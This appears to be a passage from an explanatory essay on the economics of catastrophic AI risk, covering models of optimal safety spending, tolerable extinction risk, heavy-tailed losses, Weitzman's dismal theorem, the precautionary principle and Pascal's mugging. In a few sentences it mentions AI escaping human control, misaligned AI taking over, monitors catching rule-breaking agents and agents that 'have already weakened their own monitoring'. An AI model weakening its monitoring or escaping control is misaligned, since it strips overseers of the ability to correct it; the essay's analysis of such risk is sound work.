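| Case | Optimal spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% |
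| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

More effective spending does not always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, optimal spending falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because the country removes most of that risk sooner. The last row adds as many future people as are alive today. That is a tiny fraction of the number longtermists have in mind, but it still almost doubles optimal spending.

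Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Jones gave the same results in an August 2025 talk. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones repeats the Covid comparison and the $10 million value of life, but claims only that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

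### When the best amount is zero

A country should spend nothing if even the first dollar brings less than a dollar's worth of benefit. In Jones's model this happens, approximately, when

ξ × T × WTP < 1.

T is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP is willingness to pay, the most people would give to abolish the removable part of the risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline case, the removable part is 0.5%. A life is worth about 120 years of consumption instead of 180, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and the model discounts the future. WTP is therefore 0.5% × 120 = 0.6 years of income, and the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. This is well above 1, so spending is worthwhile.

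If the initial risk, the share of it that money can remove, or ξ were five times smaller, the left-hand side would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. A large danger that nobody knows how to reduce therefore leads to the same best budget as a small one. Someone who wants to justify a budget has to show both that AI is dangerous and that the money would make it less dangerous.

### An error in the units

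The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, or $88,000 for someone who consumes $56,000 a year. In the model, this lowers that person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth about $33,000, much less than it costs. Jones himself estimates that people would give 60% of one year's income to eliminate the removable risk, so they should not give 160% to eliminate two-thirds of it.

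The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The draft measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but measures spending and income in ten-year periods. In ten-year periods, a life is worth 12 units of consumption, not 120. After this correction, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing, which becomes ξ × WTP < 1. In the baseline case the left-hand side is now 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero, as it is in most of the simulated cases.

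The rough result, 1.8% of one year's consumption or about $1,000 per person, also has to cover the whole period before the danger arrives. Over ten years, that is $100 a year, or about 0.2% of consumption. Lashkari gets the same $1,000 from the rough method and contrasts it with the baseline result, about 16% of $86,000, or almost $14,000.

The corrected model can still justify heavy spending if the risk is larger. If the initial risk is 5% (the lower of the two survey medians) and the other baseline values are unchanged, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. But the corrected model doesn't support the conclusion that a 1% risk justifies spending a sixth of national income.

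Much smaller budgets are easier to defend because they don't have to reduce the risk by much. With the lives of all Americans valued at $3.4 quadrillion, a $10 billion programme justifies its cost if it lowers the probability of extinction by 3 in a million, or 0.03% of a 1% risk. In the August talk, Jones suggested that spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, is easy to justify. To break even, one year of that spending would have to remove 0.3% of a 1% risk. The baseline assumptions, under which spending a whole year's GDP cuts the risk by a quarter, are too pessimistic to support even this, since they imply that the first $100 billion would remove only about 0.1% of the risk. But those assumptions are guesses, and a well-chosen set of tests and safeguards could easily do better.

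### Trading extinction risk against growth

Jones assumes advanced AI will arrive and asks only how much to spend on safety, although an earlier model of his weighed faster growth against extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider both questions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner who can choose between two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the economy and consumption grows by 30% a year, unless the AI turns out to have the wrong goals and kills everyone at once.

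If W₀ is total welfare in the slow-growing future, W is total welfare in the fast-growing one, and p is the chance of extinction, the planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W = W₀. The highest tolerable risk is therefore

p = 1 − W₀/W.

With a 3% discount rate and what Growiec and Prettner consider a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would accept the fast-growing future only if the risk of catastrophe were no higher than 0.28%. The planner would therefore reject it at the 10–25% risk that some heads of AI companies have mentioned.

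The result depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming very rich. Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

in which C is consumption and θ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If θ is above 1, utility is bounded. However rich people become, it can't exceed 1/(θ − 1). If θ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and enough growth can compensate for almost any risk.

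| θ | Utility | Highest tolerable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Unbounded | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | Unbounded | 45% |
| 1.5 | Bounded | 0.28% |
| 2 | Bounded | 0.001% |

The first row arises because the value of the fast-growing future becomes infinite, a problem that belongs with the discussion of extreme outcomes. The rest of the table shows that, depending on θ, a person could accept nearly even odds of extinction or refuse odds of 1 in 10,000. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find such a value. They also warn that the people who decide whether to release such an AI, including company heads and political leaders, may be unusually willing to take risks.

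The figure of 0.28% also depends on how close people already are to the ceiling on utility. In this utility function, C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and the published results correspond to a starting value of about 47,000. At that level, people already have 99.5% of the greatest possible utility when θ is 1.5, so unlimited wealth could add only another 0.5%. But a starting value of 47,000 implies that someone who now spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If the minimum were $470 a year, C would start at 100, and the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 6%. The ceiling makes the planner cautious, but the degree of caution depends on the starting value of C, which Growiec and Prettner did not set out to estimate.

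They calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe if nobody could stop it. They set θ at 1 here, which gives lower payments than their preferred values would. The planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year forever to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction together with a 1% chance that the AI's goals go wrong later and end humanity after 50 years. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the payment is about 25%. The payment to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction is 87.5%.

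These amounts are the most that the planner would pay for complete safety, which no one can currently buy. A large part of each payment is also for protecting the prospect of 30% annual growth, which is speculative. Growiec and Prettner compare the payments with today's tiny spending on AI safety and call the underinvestment "colossal". That follows only if more spending would reduce the risk. Their calculation leaves out this effect, which Jones tries to include.

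### From one person's risk to everyone's

Both calculations apply evidence about risks to individuals to the death of everyone. Workers who accept dangerous jobs typically face annual risks of around 1 in 10,000, and the value of a statistical life is reliable only for risks of roughly that size. Multiplying a value of $10 million by a 10% risk gives $1 million per person, which most people do not have and could not borrow. Someone facing certain death might give everything they own to escape it and still pay far less than $10 million. For large risks, the usual value therefore overstates what people could pay and understates what they would demand to accept the risk, since no sum would persuade most people to accept certain death.

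People often pay nothing at all to avoid very small risks, which makes it difficult to value a life in such cases. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner reasoned that people pay proportionately less as risks become extremely small. He therefore valued a life at only $50,000 for such risks, and put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. One of his examples was a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. If the chance of this was 1 in 10 million a year, the expected cost was $60 million a year, enough to matter when deciding whether the experiments were worth running.

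Posner's reduced value is hard to justify as a guide for governments. A pollutant that gave each of 340 million Americans a 1 in 10 million chance of dying would kill about 34 people, and an agency would normally value preventing those deaths at $340 million. At Posner's $50,000 per life, the figure would be $1.7 million, although just as many people would die. Individuals who ignore a risk of 1 in 10 million may find it too small to think about. But even Posner's low valuation gives a loss six times the $100 trillion used in the first section, so the $10 billion programme would break even at a probability of about 0.02%.

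Posner also suggested working backwards from what a government already spends on preventing a catastrophe to the probability at which that spending would break even. Officials can then judge whether the real probability is higher or lower, which is often easier than estimating it from scratch.

Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. Suppose every American faces a separate 1% chance of dying. About 3.4 million people will die, but the country will go on. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone dies together. The expected number of deaths is the same, and an agency would put the same value on preventing them, but most people would consider the second danger worse because nothing of the society would remain. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for this reaction. A family or a species can survive scattered deaths by having children,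 but it can't recover from the death of everyone at once, so natural selection should have made us more averse to shared risks than to individual ones.

If that is right, $3.4 quadrillion is too low for the extinction of the US population. The method also leaves out catastrophes that kill nobody. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment people find in work. An agency can't estimate the cost of a permanent dictatorship by counting deaths, even if most citizens would pay a great deal to avoid one.

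### How much risk a dollar removes

Uncertainty about how bad extinction would be matters less than uncertainty about what safety spending would achieve. Halving or doubling the value of a life changes the break-even probability by a factor of two. Estimates of how much a safety programme would reduce the risk could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Some programmes might even increase the risk, for example if research meant to make AI controllable also helped companies build more powerful systems.

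Lashkari questioned Jones's assumption that 1% more spending would lower the risk by 0.01%. There is no obvious way to test it. Researchers can test a vaccine by comparing infections among people who did and did not receive it, but no one can count the AI catastrophes that a programme prevented. Researchers can measure intermediate results, such as how often a monitoring system catches an agent that breaks its instructions. But to estimate how much a better catch rate lowers the chance of extinction, they must still judge how a catastrophe would happen and whether the monitor would be in a position to detect it.

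Lashkari estimated that all investment in AI was about 1% of US GDP when he discussed the paper, and that the country spent between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change. A safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would have been about 16 times the investment in AI. Too few people know how to do safety research for that much money to be useful quickly. The first few billion dollars would probably achieve far more per dollar than the rest, because they would fund the most promising work.

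Another question is what to count as spending. Jones treats safety as something a country can buy while AI development proceeds as before. Lashkari objects that most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk would also affect how AI develops. Jones's model leaves out the benefits that people would forgo as a result, so it is better for evaluating testing and research than for evaluating a pause.

### US rules for cost-benefit analysis

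American agencies already have instructions for calculations like these in Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) found that no public regulatory analysis had tried to estimate the value of preventing an AI system from pursuing harmful goals, or of preventing a pandemic or a bioterrorist attack. He also noted that the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks as zero.

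Phillips-Robins proposed amending the circular so that agencies would quantify the costs and benefits of rules on catastrophic risks and also justify those rules in words. The written justification matters because, when the potential loss is enormous, a tiny change in an uncertain probability can greatly change the result. He said agencies should not ignore a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold, but rejected the precautionary principle as a substitute for the calculation, partly because it often leaves unclear what a regulator should do.

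The Biden administration issued a revised circular in November 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, which has no method for valuing human extinction. The 2003 version also sets higher annual discount rates, 3% and 7%, compared with 2% in the 2023 version. A $10 million benefit 20 years from now is worth $6.7 million today at 2%, but only $2.6 million at 7%. For a measure against a catastrophe in the 2040s to break even, the probability must therefore be about two and a half times as high at 7% as at 2%. For a danger three years away the difference is only about 15%, so someone who shares Amodei's expectations about the speed of AI progress has little reason to care which version applies.

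The circular's coverage probably matters more than its discount rates. Phillips-Robins points out that it applies only to official rulemaking, which is just part of what agencies do. An agency that proposes a rule on AI has to estimate the rule's costs and benefits, but an agency that proposes nothing doesn't have to estimate the expected cost of doing nothing. He suggested an executive order requiring agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with expert estimates of probability and size, whether or not they planned to regulate.

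### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers usually estimate losses from past claims, but AI catastrophes have produced none. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes borrowing a method that the US government uses for terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with private insurers. Every year the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires insurers to calculate what it would cost them.

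In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over several data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings affected and the time needed to restore the cloud service (up to a week). Insurers then estimate the property damage, the economic effects and the disability claims, and how much they and the government would each pay. In an earlier exercise, the estimated cost of an attack on nuclear power plants was more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond.

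Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI, with scenarios such as a financial meltdown or the collapse of essential infrastructure. They estimate that the terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version would be good value even if it only occasionally improved a decision. Cutting the chance of wasting $10 billion on the wrong measure by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected $10 million.

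The exercise would supply one of the missing values in the expected-cost formula, the size of the loss, for disasters that an economy survives. If insurers estimated the loss from Amodei's captured-internet scenario at $3 trillion instead of $300 billion, the break-even probability of the $10 billion programme would drop from 33% to 3.3%. Insurers have nothing useful to add about extinction, since no one would be left to make a claim.

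The answers also would not show how likely a disaster is, because the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack has happened. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less prominence to the least plausible catastrophes. Underwriting could temper exaggerated estimates of damage, but an expensive and wildly improbable scenario would still produce a frightening total, which newspapers might report without saying how improbable the scenario is. The Treasury could reduce this problem by asking separately for a probability, although insurers have no special knowledge of whether AI agents will escape human control.

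Carpenter and colleagues admit that AI disasters could be global and could trigger one another, which would make them much harder to price than a bomb in one city. They respond that many of the consequences, such as a week without cloud computing, would be the same regardless of the cause, and that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001.

Insurers may not volunteer for the work. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes an industry that is withdrawing from AI risks, and Carpenter and colleagues doubt that companies would take part on the same scale without government pressure. The terrorism programme depends on Congress renewing it, and Congress had still not approved the next renewal on the 25th anniversary of the 9/11 attacks (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11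 Still Waits for Reauthorization*).

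## How extreme outcomes dominate the sum

The Treasury's exercise prices one imagined attack at a time. A real danger can cause losses of many sizes, and the rarest and largest can account for nearly all of the expected cost. Suppose AI is sure to cause some loss over the next few decades, with a 90% chance that it is $10 billion, a 9.9% chance that it is $1 trillion and a 0.1% chance that it is $10,000 trillion, the value of a billion lives at $10 million each.

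| Loss | Probability | Contribution to expected cost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 90% | $9 billion | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | 9.9% | $99 billion | 1% |
| $10,000 trillion | 0.1% | $10 trillion | 98.9% |

The expected cost is $10.1 trillion, about a thousand times the loss that will probably occur. Research into the most likely outcome would hardly change this figure. Doubling the $10 billion loss would raise the total by less than 0.1%, whereas doubling the probability of the worst outcome from 0.1% to 0.2% would almost double it. This also changes priorities for prevention. Cutting the probability of the worst outcome from 0.1% to 0.098% would be worth $200 billion, compared with $108 billion for preventing both of the smaller losses altogether.

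### Heavy tails

How much extreme outcomes matter depends on how quickly their probability falls as they get larger. Adult heights roughly follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has thin tails, meaning that the probability falls very quickly. Nobody is twice as tall as the average person, so very tall people have almost no effect on the average. In a heavy-tailed distribution (economists often say fat-tailed), the probability falls so slowly that a few huge cases make up much of the total.

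For example, Conte and Kelly (2021) report in *Understanding the Improbable* that the normal distribution that best fits American hurricane damage would put only 1 storm in 100 above $31.1 billion, but 3 of the last 71 storms up to 2017 exceeded that. They add that in heavy-tailed data the worst case so far is a poor guide to the next record. A new 100-metre sprint record usually beats the old one by a few hundredths of a second, but the next record disaster may be far worse than the last.

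The standard heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m/x)^α.

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α, the tail index, sets how fast the probability falls as losses grow. If α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1), which is 2m when α is 2 and 11m when α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. When α is exactly 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as likely, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion add as much to the average as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, and every further tenfold range adds the same amount again.

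No real loss is infinite, because there is only so much to destroy. But if we put a ceiling on the losses, the expected loss may depend mainly on the ceiling. With a minimum loss of $1 billion and an α of 0.5, the expected loss is about $630 billion if no loss can exceed $100 trillion, and $6.3 trillion if the ceiling is $10,000 trillion. We can't use data to choose between these ceilings when nobody has seen a loss near either of them.

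Ordinary outcomes aren't enough to tell how heavy a distribution's tail is. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compared a Pareto and a normal distribution for how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both gave a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. But the Pareto distribution gave a 1.4% chance of more than 10°C, which is 20,000 times the normal distribution's 0.00007%.

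### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, thought heavy tails were close to unavoidable when people have to judge an unprecedented danger from limited experience. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, set out the argument as a "dismal theorem". It makes four assumptions:

1. People are averse to risk, so an extra dollar matters more to them the poorer they are.
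2. The growth of consumption equals an average plus a random shock, and a scale factor (the spread) determines how large the shocks are.
3. Nobody knows the spread, and nobody can set a firm upper limit on it in advance.
4. People have only a finite number of observations from which to estimate it.

Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let Y be its logarithm. An extra unit of consumption in the future is worth C^(−θ), or e^(−θY), where θ measures aversion to risk, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. The value today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is the average of this over everything that might happen, reduced by the discount factor β:

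β × E[e^(−θY)].

If Y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and a known spread s, the result is β × e^(−θμ + θ²s²/2), which is finite. Someone who has to estimate s must average over all the values it might have, including some very large ones. The resulting mixture of normal distributions is a Student's t distribution, which has heavy tails. With ten observations, the probability of a shock that falls below the average by ten times the estimated spread is about 1 in 1.3 million, compared with about 1 in 10²³ if the spread were known.

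The value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially as Y falls, while the probability of such low values shrinks only as a power of Y. The exponential growth eventually outweighs the shrinking probability, so the average value is infinite. More observations postpone the point where this happens but can't prevent it. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything they have now to guarantee a little more consumption in the worst possible future.

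Weitzman did not take it literally. He put a floor under consumption by introducing λ, a version of the value of a statistical life that stands for civilisation, or even all life on Earth, measured in years of consumption per person. If θ is 2 and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is q, the share of consumption people would give up to remove that chance is

qλ / (1 + qλ).

In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000 and q is 0.5%, so people would give up 83% of their consumption. If λ were 100, roughly his figure for an individual life, they would give up 33%, and if it were 10,000, they would give up 98%. No one knows which value of λ is right for a whole civilisation.

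In the 2011 article, Weitzman says the lasting problem is that cost-benefit results can depend on assumptions about extremes that nobody can check. He calls the infinity a "side show" and objects to analysts who set small, imprecise probabilities to exactly zero.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes, but he thought climate change more worrying. He judged a danger by how far experience and prior knowledge let us put limits on it. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits, for example. He also doubted that genetically modified crops would overrun wild plants, because natural selection has already acted on countless genetic combinations. By that test, superhuman AI now looks at least as worrying as climate change, because neither experience nor any well-established theory lets us put limits on the damage it could do.

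### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, accepted the mathematics but thought its assumptions too strong, including the assumption that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, because societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinous.

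Nordhaus also doubted that the tail is heavy enough to make expected utility infinitely negative. If 1/C has a Pareto tail, that happens only when θ is at least α + 1. To estimate α, he collected data on ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, α was around 4.2, and for the few falls of more than 70% it was about 2.4. Even with the lower estimate, θ would have to be at least about 3.4, well above the 2 that Weitzman used.

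These data are weak evidence about a global catastrophe. Wars, revolutions and collapsing commodity prices caused most of the falls, and the countries could still trade with an undamaged world. The tail in Weitzman's model is also much heavier than any that Nordhaus tested, because the logarithm of consumption follows a power law, rather than consumption itself. Nordhaus concluded only that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", and he named "robotic enslavement" among the events that justify careful attention to tails.

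Nordhaus's most useful objection for AI is that the theorem doesn't evaluate any policy. It values a guarantee of consumption in the worst future, which nobody can buy. He points out that if no measure could stop the largest asteroids, they should have no effect on policy, however terrible they are. Jones's model led to the same conclusion about AI dangers that money can't reduce.

Later work mostly replaced infinity with finite amounts that still depend on the floor on consumption. Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to grow without limit. In a study that Conte and Kelly review, people would pay 10% of consumption every year to prevent all warming if consumption could never fall below 0.5% of its current level. They would pay 99% if the floor were one ten-millionth of the current level.

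In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2022) estimated the tail index of the damage figures from three climate models. They report that two of the models did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates. Another modelling study, *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011), found that extreme outcomes strongly affect the results but that discounting can still matter.

Nordhaus would call this weak tail dominance, meaning that the extremes matter greatly but the answer settles as an analyst includes ever rarer events. Under strong tail dominance, the answer never settles. The three-outcome example at the start of this section is of the weak kind. An expected-cost calculation for AI can be too, provided that the analyst states the worst loss they allow and shows how the answer changes when they raise that limit.

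### Risks of ruin

Some writers would rather not calculate when everything is at stake. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, hold that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public worldwide unless its safety is nearly certain, and that those who propose the action must prove it is safe. According to NECSI's *Precautionary Principle*, a summary from an institute where two of them work, even large and probable benefits "do not outweigh" a small chance of ruin.

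Ruin differs from other losses because a ruined gambler cannot keep playing. Over enough years, even a small constant risk makes ruin almost certain. If the risk is 0.1% a year, society has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. An average that sets each year's benefits against that year's small risk leaves out that the benefits will almost certainly end.

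The rule would stop almost everything if it applied to every remote danger, so its proponents confine it to harm that can spread across the world. Taleb and colleagues would severely limit genetically modified crops, which they think could do global damage, but they consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood. The rule would also cover advanced AI, since people can copy software to every country within hours.

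The arithmetic of ruin assumes that the risk never falls towards zero. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total chance of ruin would be only about 2%. The risk from building superhuman AI might follow a similar pattern, staying high for some years and then falling once people had learned to control it. Accepting a 2% risk might still be reckless, but ruin would no longer be certain, and people would again have to weigh the risk against the benefits of taking it.

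People also disagree about who is competent to say that ruin is possible. The Parrott Lab, a crop genetics group at the University of Georgia, complains that the paper's story, in which one modified crop takes over the world's fields and a new disease then destroys it, ignores biological constraints. When a biologist made similar criticisms, Taleb accused him of the "carpenter fallacy", which is to ask the person who built a roulette wheel about the odds of winning. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked this reply, though he says he does not agree with everything Taleb writes (Gelman, 2015).

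The reply is right that biologists have no special skill at reasoning about rare events, but whether a crop can cause global ruin is a biological question, and the ruin argument doesn't apply until someone has answered it. With AI, too, people have to show from knowledge of how the systems work that ruin is a real possibility before they can base recommendations on the mathematics of ruin.

### Several catastrophes at once

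AI is one of several possible catastrophes, and assessing each separately can go badly wrong. *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, showed that even if preventing each catastrophe on its own is worth more than it costs, preventing all of them may not be.

In their model, people would give up a share w of their consumption for ever to remove one catastrophe, and removing it actually costs a share τ. For each catastrophe i, define

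Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−θ) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−θ) − 1.

If θ is above 1, the best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one that maximises

(1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) / (the product of the (1 + Kᵢ)).

The benefits add, but the costs multiply because each payment leaves people poorer and makes the next one hurt more. The table applies this rule to five identical catastrophes, with θ = 2. Removing any one of them alone is worth 20% of consumption and costs 15%.

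| Number prevented | Worth, share of consumption | Cost, share of consumption | Net gain, as a change in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | +6.3% |
| 2 | 33% | 28% | +8.4% |
| 3 | 43% | 39% | +7.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 48% | +4.4% |
| 5 | 56% | 56% | −0.2% |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but society should carry out only two of them. Doing all five would leave people slightly worse off than doing nothing. This problem almost disappears when the costs and benefits are small. If each project were worth 0.2% of consumption and cost 0.15%, society should carry out all five. A government can therefore judge an AI testing programme in isolation, but it should consider what else it wants to prevent before judging a long halt to AI development.

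That model is about disasters that leave people alive but poorer. Extinction risks interact in the opposite way. If humanity faces two independent extinction risks of 50% each, its chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one risk raises that chance by 25 percentage points, and then removing the other raises it by 50. So making AI safe is worth more if the world has also dealt with engineered pandemics.

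### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Weitzman compared his position to advice about fire insurance. If one adviser says you need a policy and an equally credible one says you don't, you shouldn't toss a coin, because being wrong without insurance is much worse than being wrong with it. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) gives a numerical example. If you are 60% confident in an adviser who puts the annual chance of losing your $500,000 house at 1 in 10,000, and 40% confident in one who says 1 in 1,000, your expected loss is $230 a year, so a $200 policy is worth buying. The estimate you trust less accounts for 87% of that expected loss.

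This reasoning is sensible for houses, but it also gives the most influence to whoever makes the most alarming claim. Critics therefore often compare worry about AI to Pascal's wager.

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that we should try to believe in God, because if God exists the reward is infinite. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, however unlikely God's existence is. Rendall explains that the same arithmetic defeats the argument. Someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger might still end up a believer, so going out for a hamburger has infinite expected value too. There might also be a jealous god who punishes believers in the wrong religion, in which case belief risks an infinite loss.

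Rendall replies that human extinction would be an enormous loss but a finite one, so we can still compare probabilities. That removes the hamburger problem, though not every difficulty. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in a quadrillion, so the mugger offers him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected value is a thousand happy days, far more than the wallet is worth. If Pascal becomes more doubtful, the mugger can promise more.

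Extreme gains can distort an expected-value calculation as much as extreme losses. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough gain to a certain, modest one. Expected-value reasoning is fanatical unless there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be. Growiec and Prettner's planner is fanatical when θ is 0.7, accepting any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for endless rapid growth.

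Rejecting fanaticism also has a drawback, because it means refusing some exchanges that look good. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine someone who is certain of one more year of happy life. She can exchange this for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then exchange that for a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and each looks good. But after 50,000 of them, she has less than one chance in a billion trillion of surviving the day.

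If she accepts every exchange, she is reckless. If she stops somewhere, she is timid, because she turns down a vast improvement to avoid a tiny extra risk, and would do so even if the improvement were much greater. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options unattractive, and show that every theory of choice under risk leads to one of them.

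### Ways to avoid fanaticism

One way to reject the mugger's offer is to put a limit on utility. However many days the mugger promises, their value can't exceed the limit, so a small enough probability makes the offer worthless. The drawback is timidity near the limit. If losing 8 billion lives is already close to the worst possible outcome, losing 80 billion is hardly any worse. How close an outcome is to the limit might also depend on how many people have lived happily elsewhere in the universe, which seems irrelevant to a decision about AI on Earth. And a limit doesn't justify ignoring a 1% chance of extinction, unless the limit is so low that extinction itself hardly matters.

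People can also ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero, since a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying in the next day. Any such threshold is arbitrary, and dividing a larger risk into smaller parts can bring each part below it. A 1% risk of extinction per century is about 1 in 3.7 million per day, so someone who ignored everything below one in a million could ignore it every day for a hundred years. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would also have let the Manhattan Project physicists ignore the chance that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which Rendall gives as about three in a million. He thinks they were right to take it into account.

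A subtler response is to become more sceptical as the claimed stakes rise. Very few people can decide the fate of a large number of others, so the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability we assign to such a claim should fall in proportion to that number. The mugger then gains nothing by promising more. Ordinary experience also supports some scepticism, because when we choose the largest of many uncertain estimates, it tends to be too high.

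But this approach can lead us to dismiss true warnings. An astronomer who sees an asteroid heading for Earth is making a claim about 8 billion lives, and would need very strong evidence to overcome such a penalty, which telescopes can provide. If the claim were about a trillion trillion future lives, almost no evidence could be strong enough, and people who really could affect that many lives could almost never believe it.

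### When precaution causes the catastrophe

Precaution can also have disastrous consequences. Rendall cites an example from the philosopher Neil Manson in which cuts in carbon emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarists come to power and a nuclear war follows. A pause in AI development could likewise let a reckless developer take the lead, or delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. If each catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, then acting and not acting are both infinitely bad, and the calculation gives no reason to choose either. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports that Nordhaus feared anyone who accepted the dismal theorem would dissolve in "a sea of anxiety" over endless possible disasters.

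With finite losses, the objection becomes a correction to the break-even formula. Let q now be the probability that the measure itself causes a catastrophe of the same size. The measure is worth its cost if

C < (p × r − q) × L.

If the chance q that a measure backfires is larger than the risk it removes, p × r, the measure does more harm than good, and a larger loss L increases the net harm. For example, if the risk of catastrophe is 1% and a measure removes a thousandth of it, p × r is 1 in 100,000. A 1 in 50,000 chance of backfiring is then enough to make the measure harmful on balance. Someone who appeals to enormous stakes still has to show that the measure lowers the total risk.

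Rendall proposes acting only on dangers that have a well-understood cause and where we have good reason to think that one course is riskier than the other. For many imagined disasters, such as television signals that attract hostile aliens, we have almost no idea which course is riskier. AI is somewhere between such cases and climate change. Researchers have described how a system might escape control, and agents have already weakened their own monitoring, but the effect of a pause on competition between countries is much harder to predict. There are few ways a testing programme or a response plan could cause a catastrophe, so q is a much smaller problem for preparation than for restriction.

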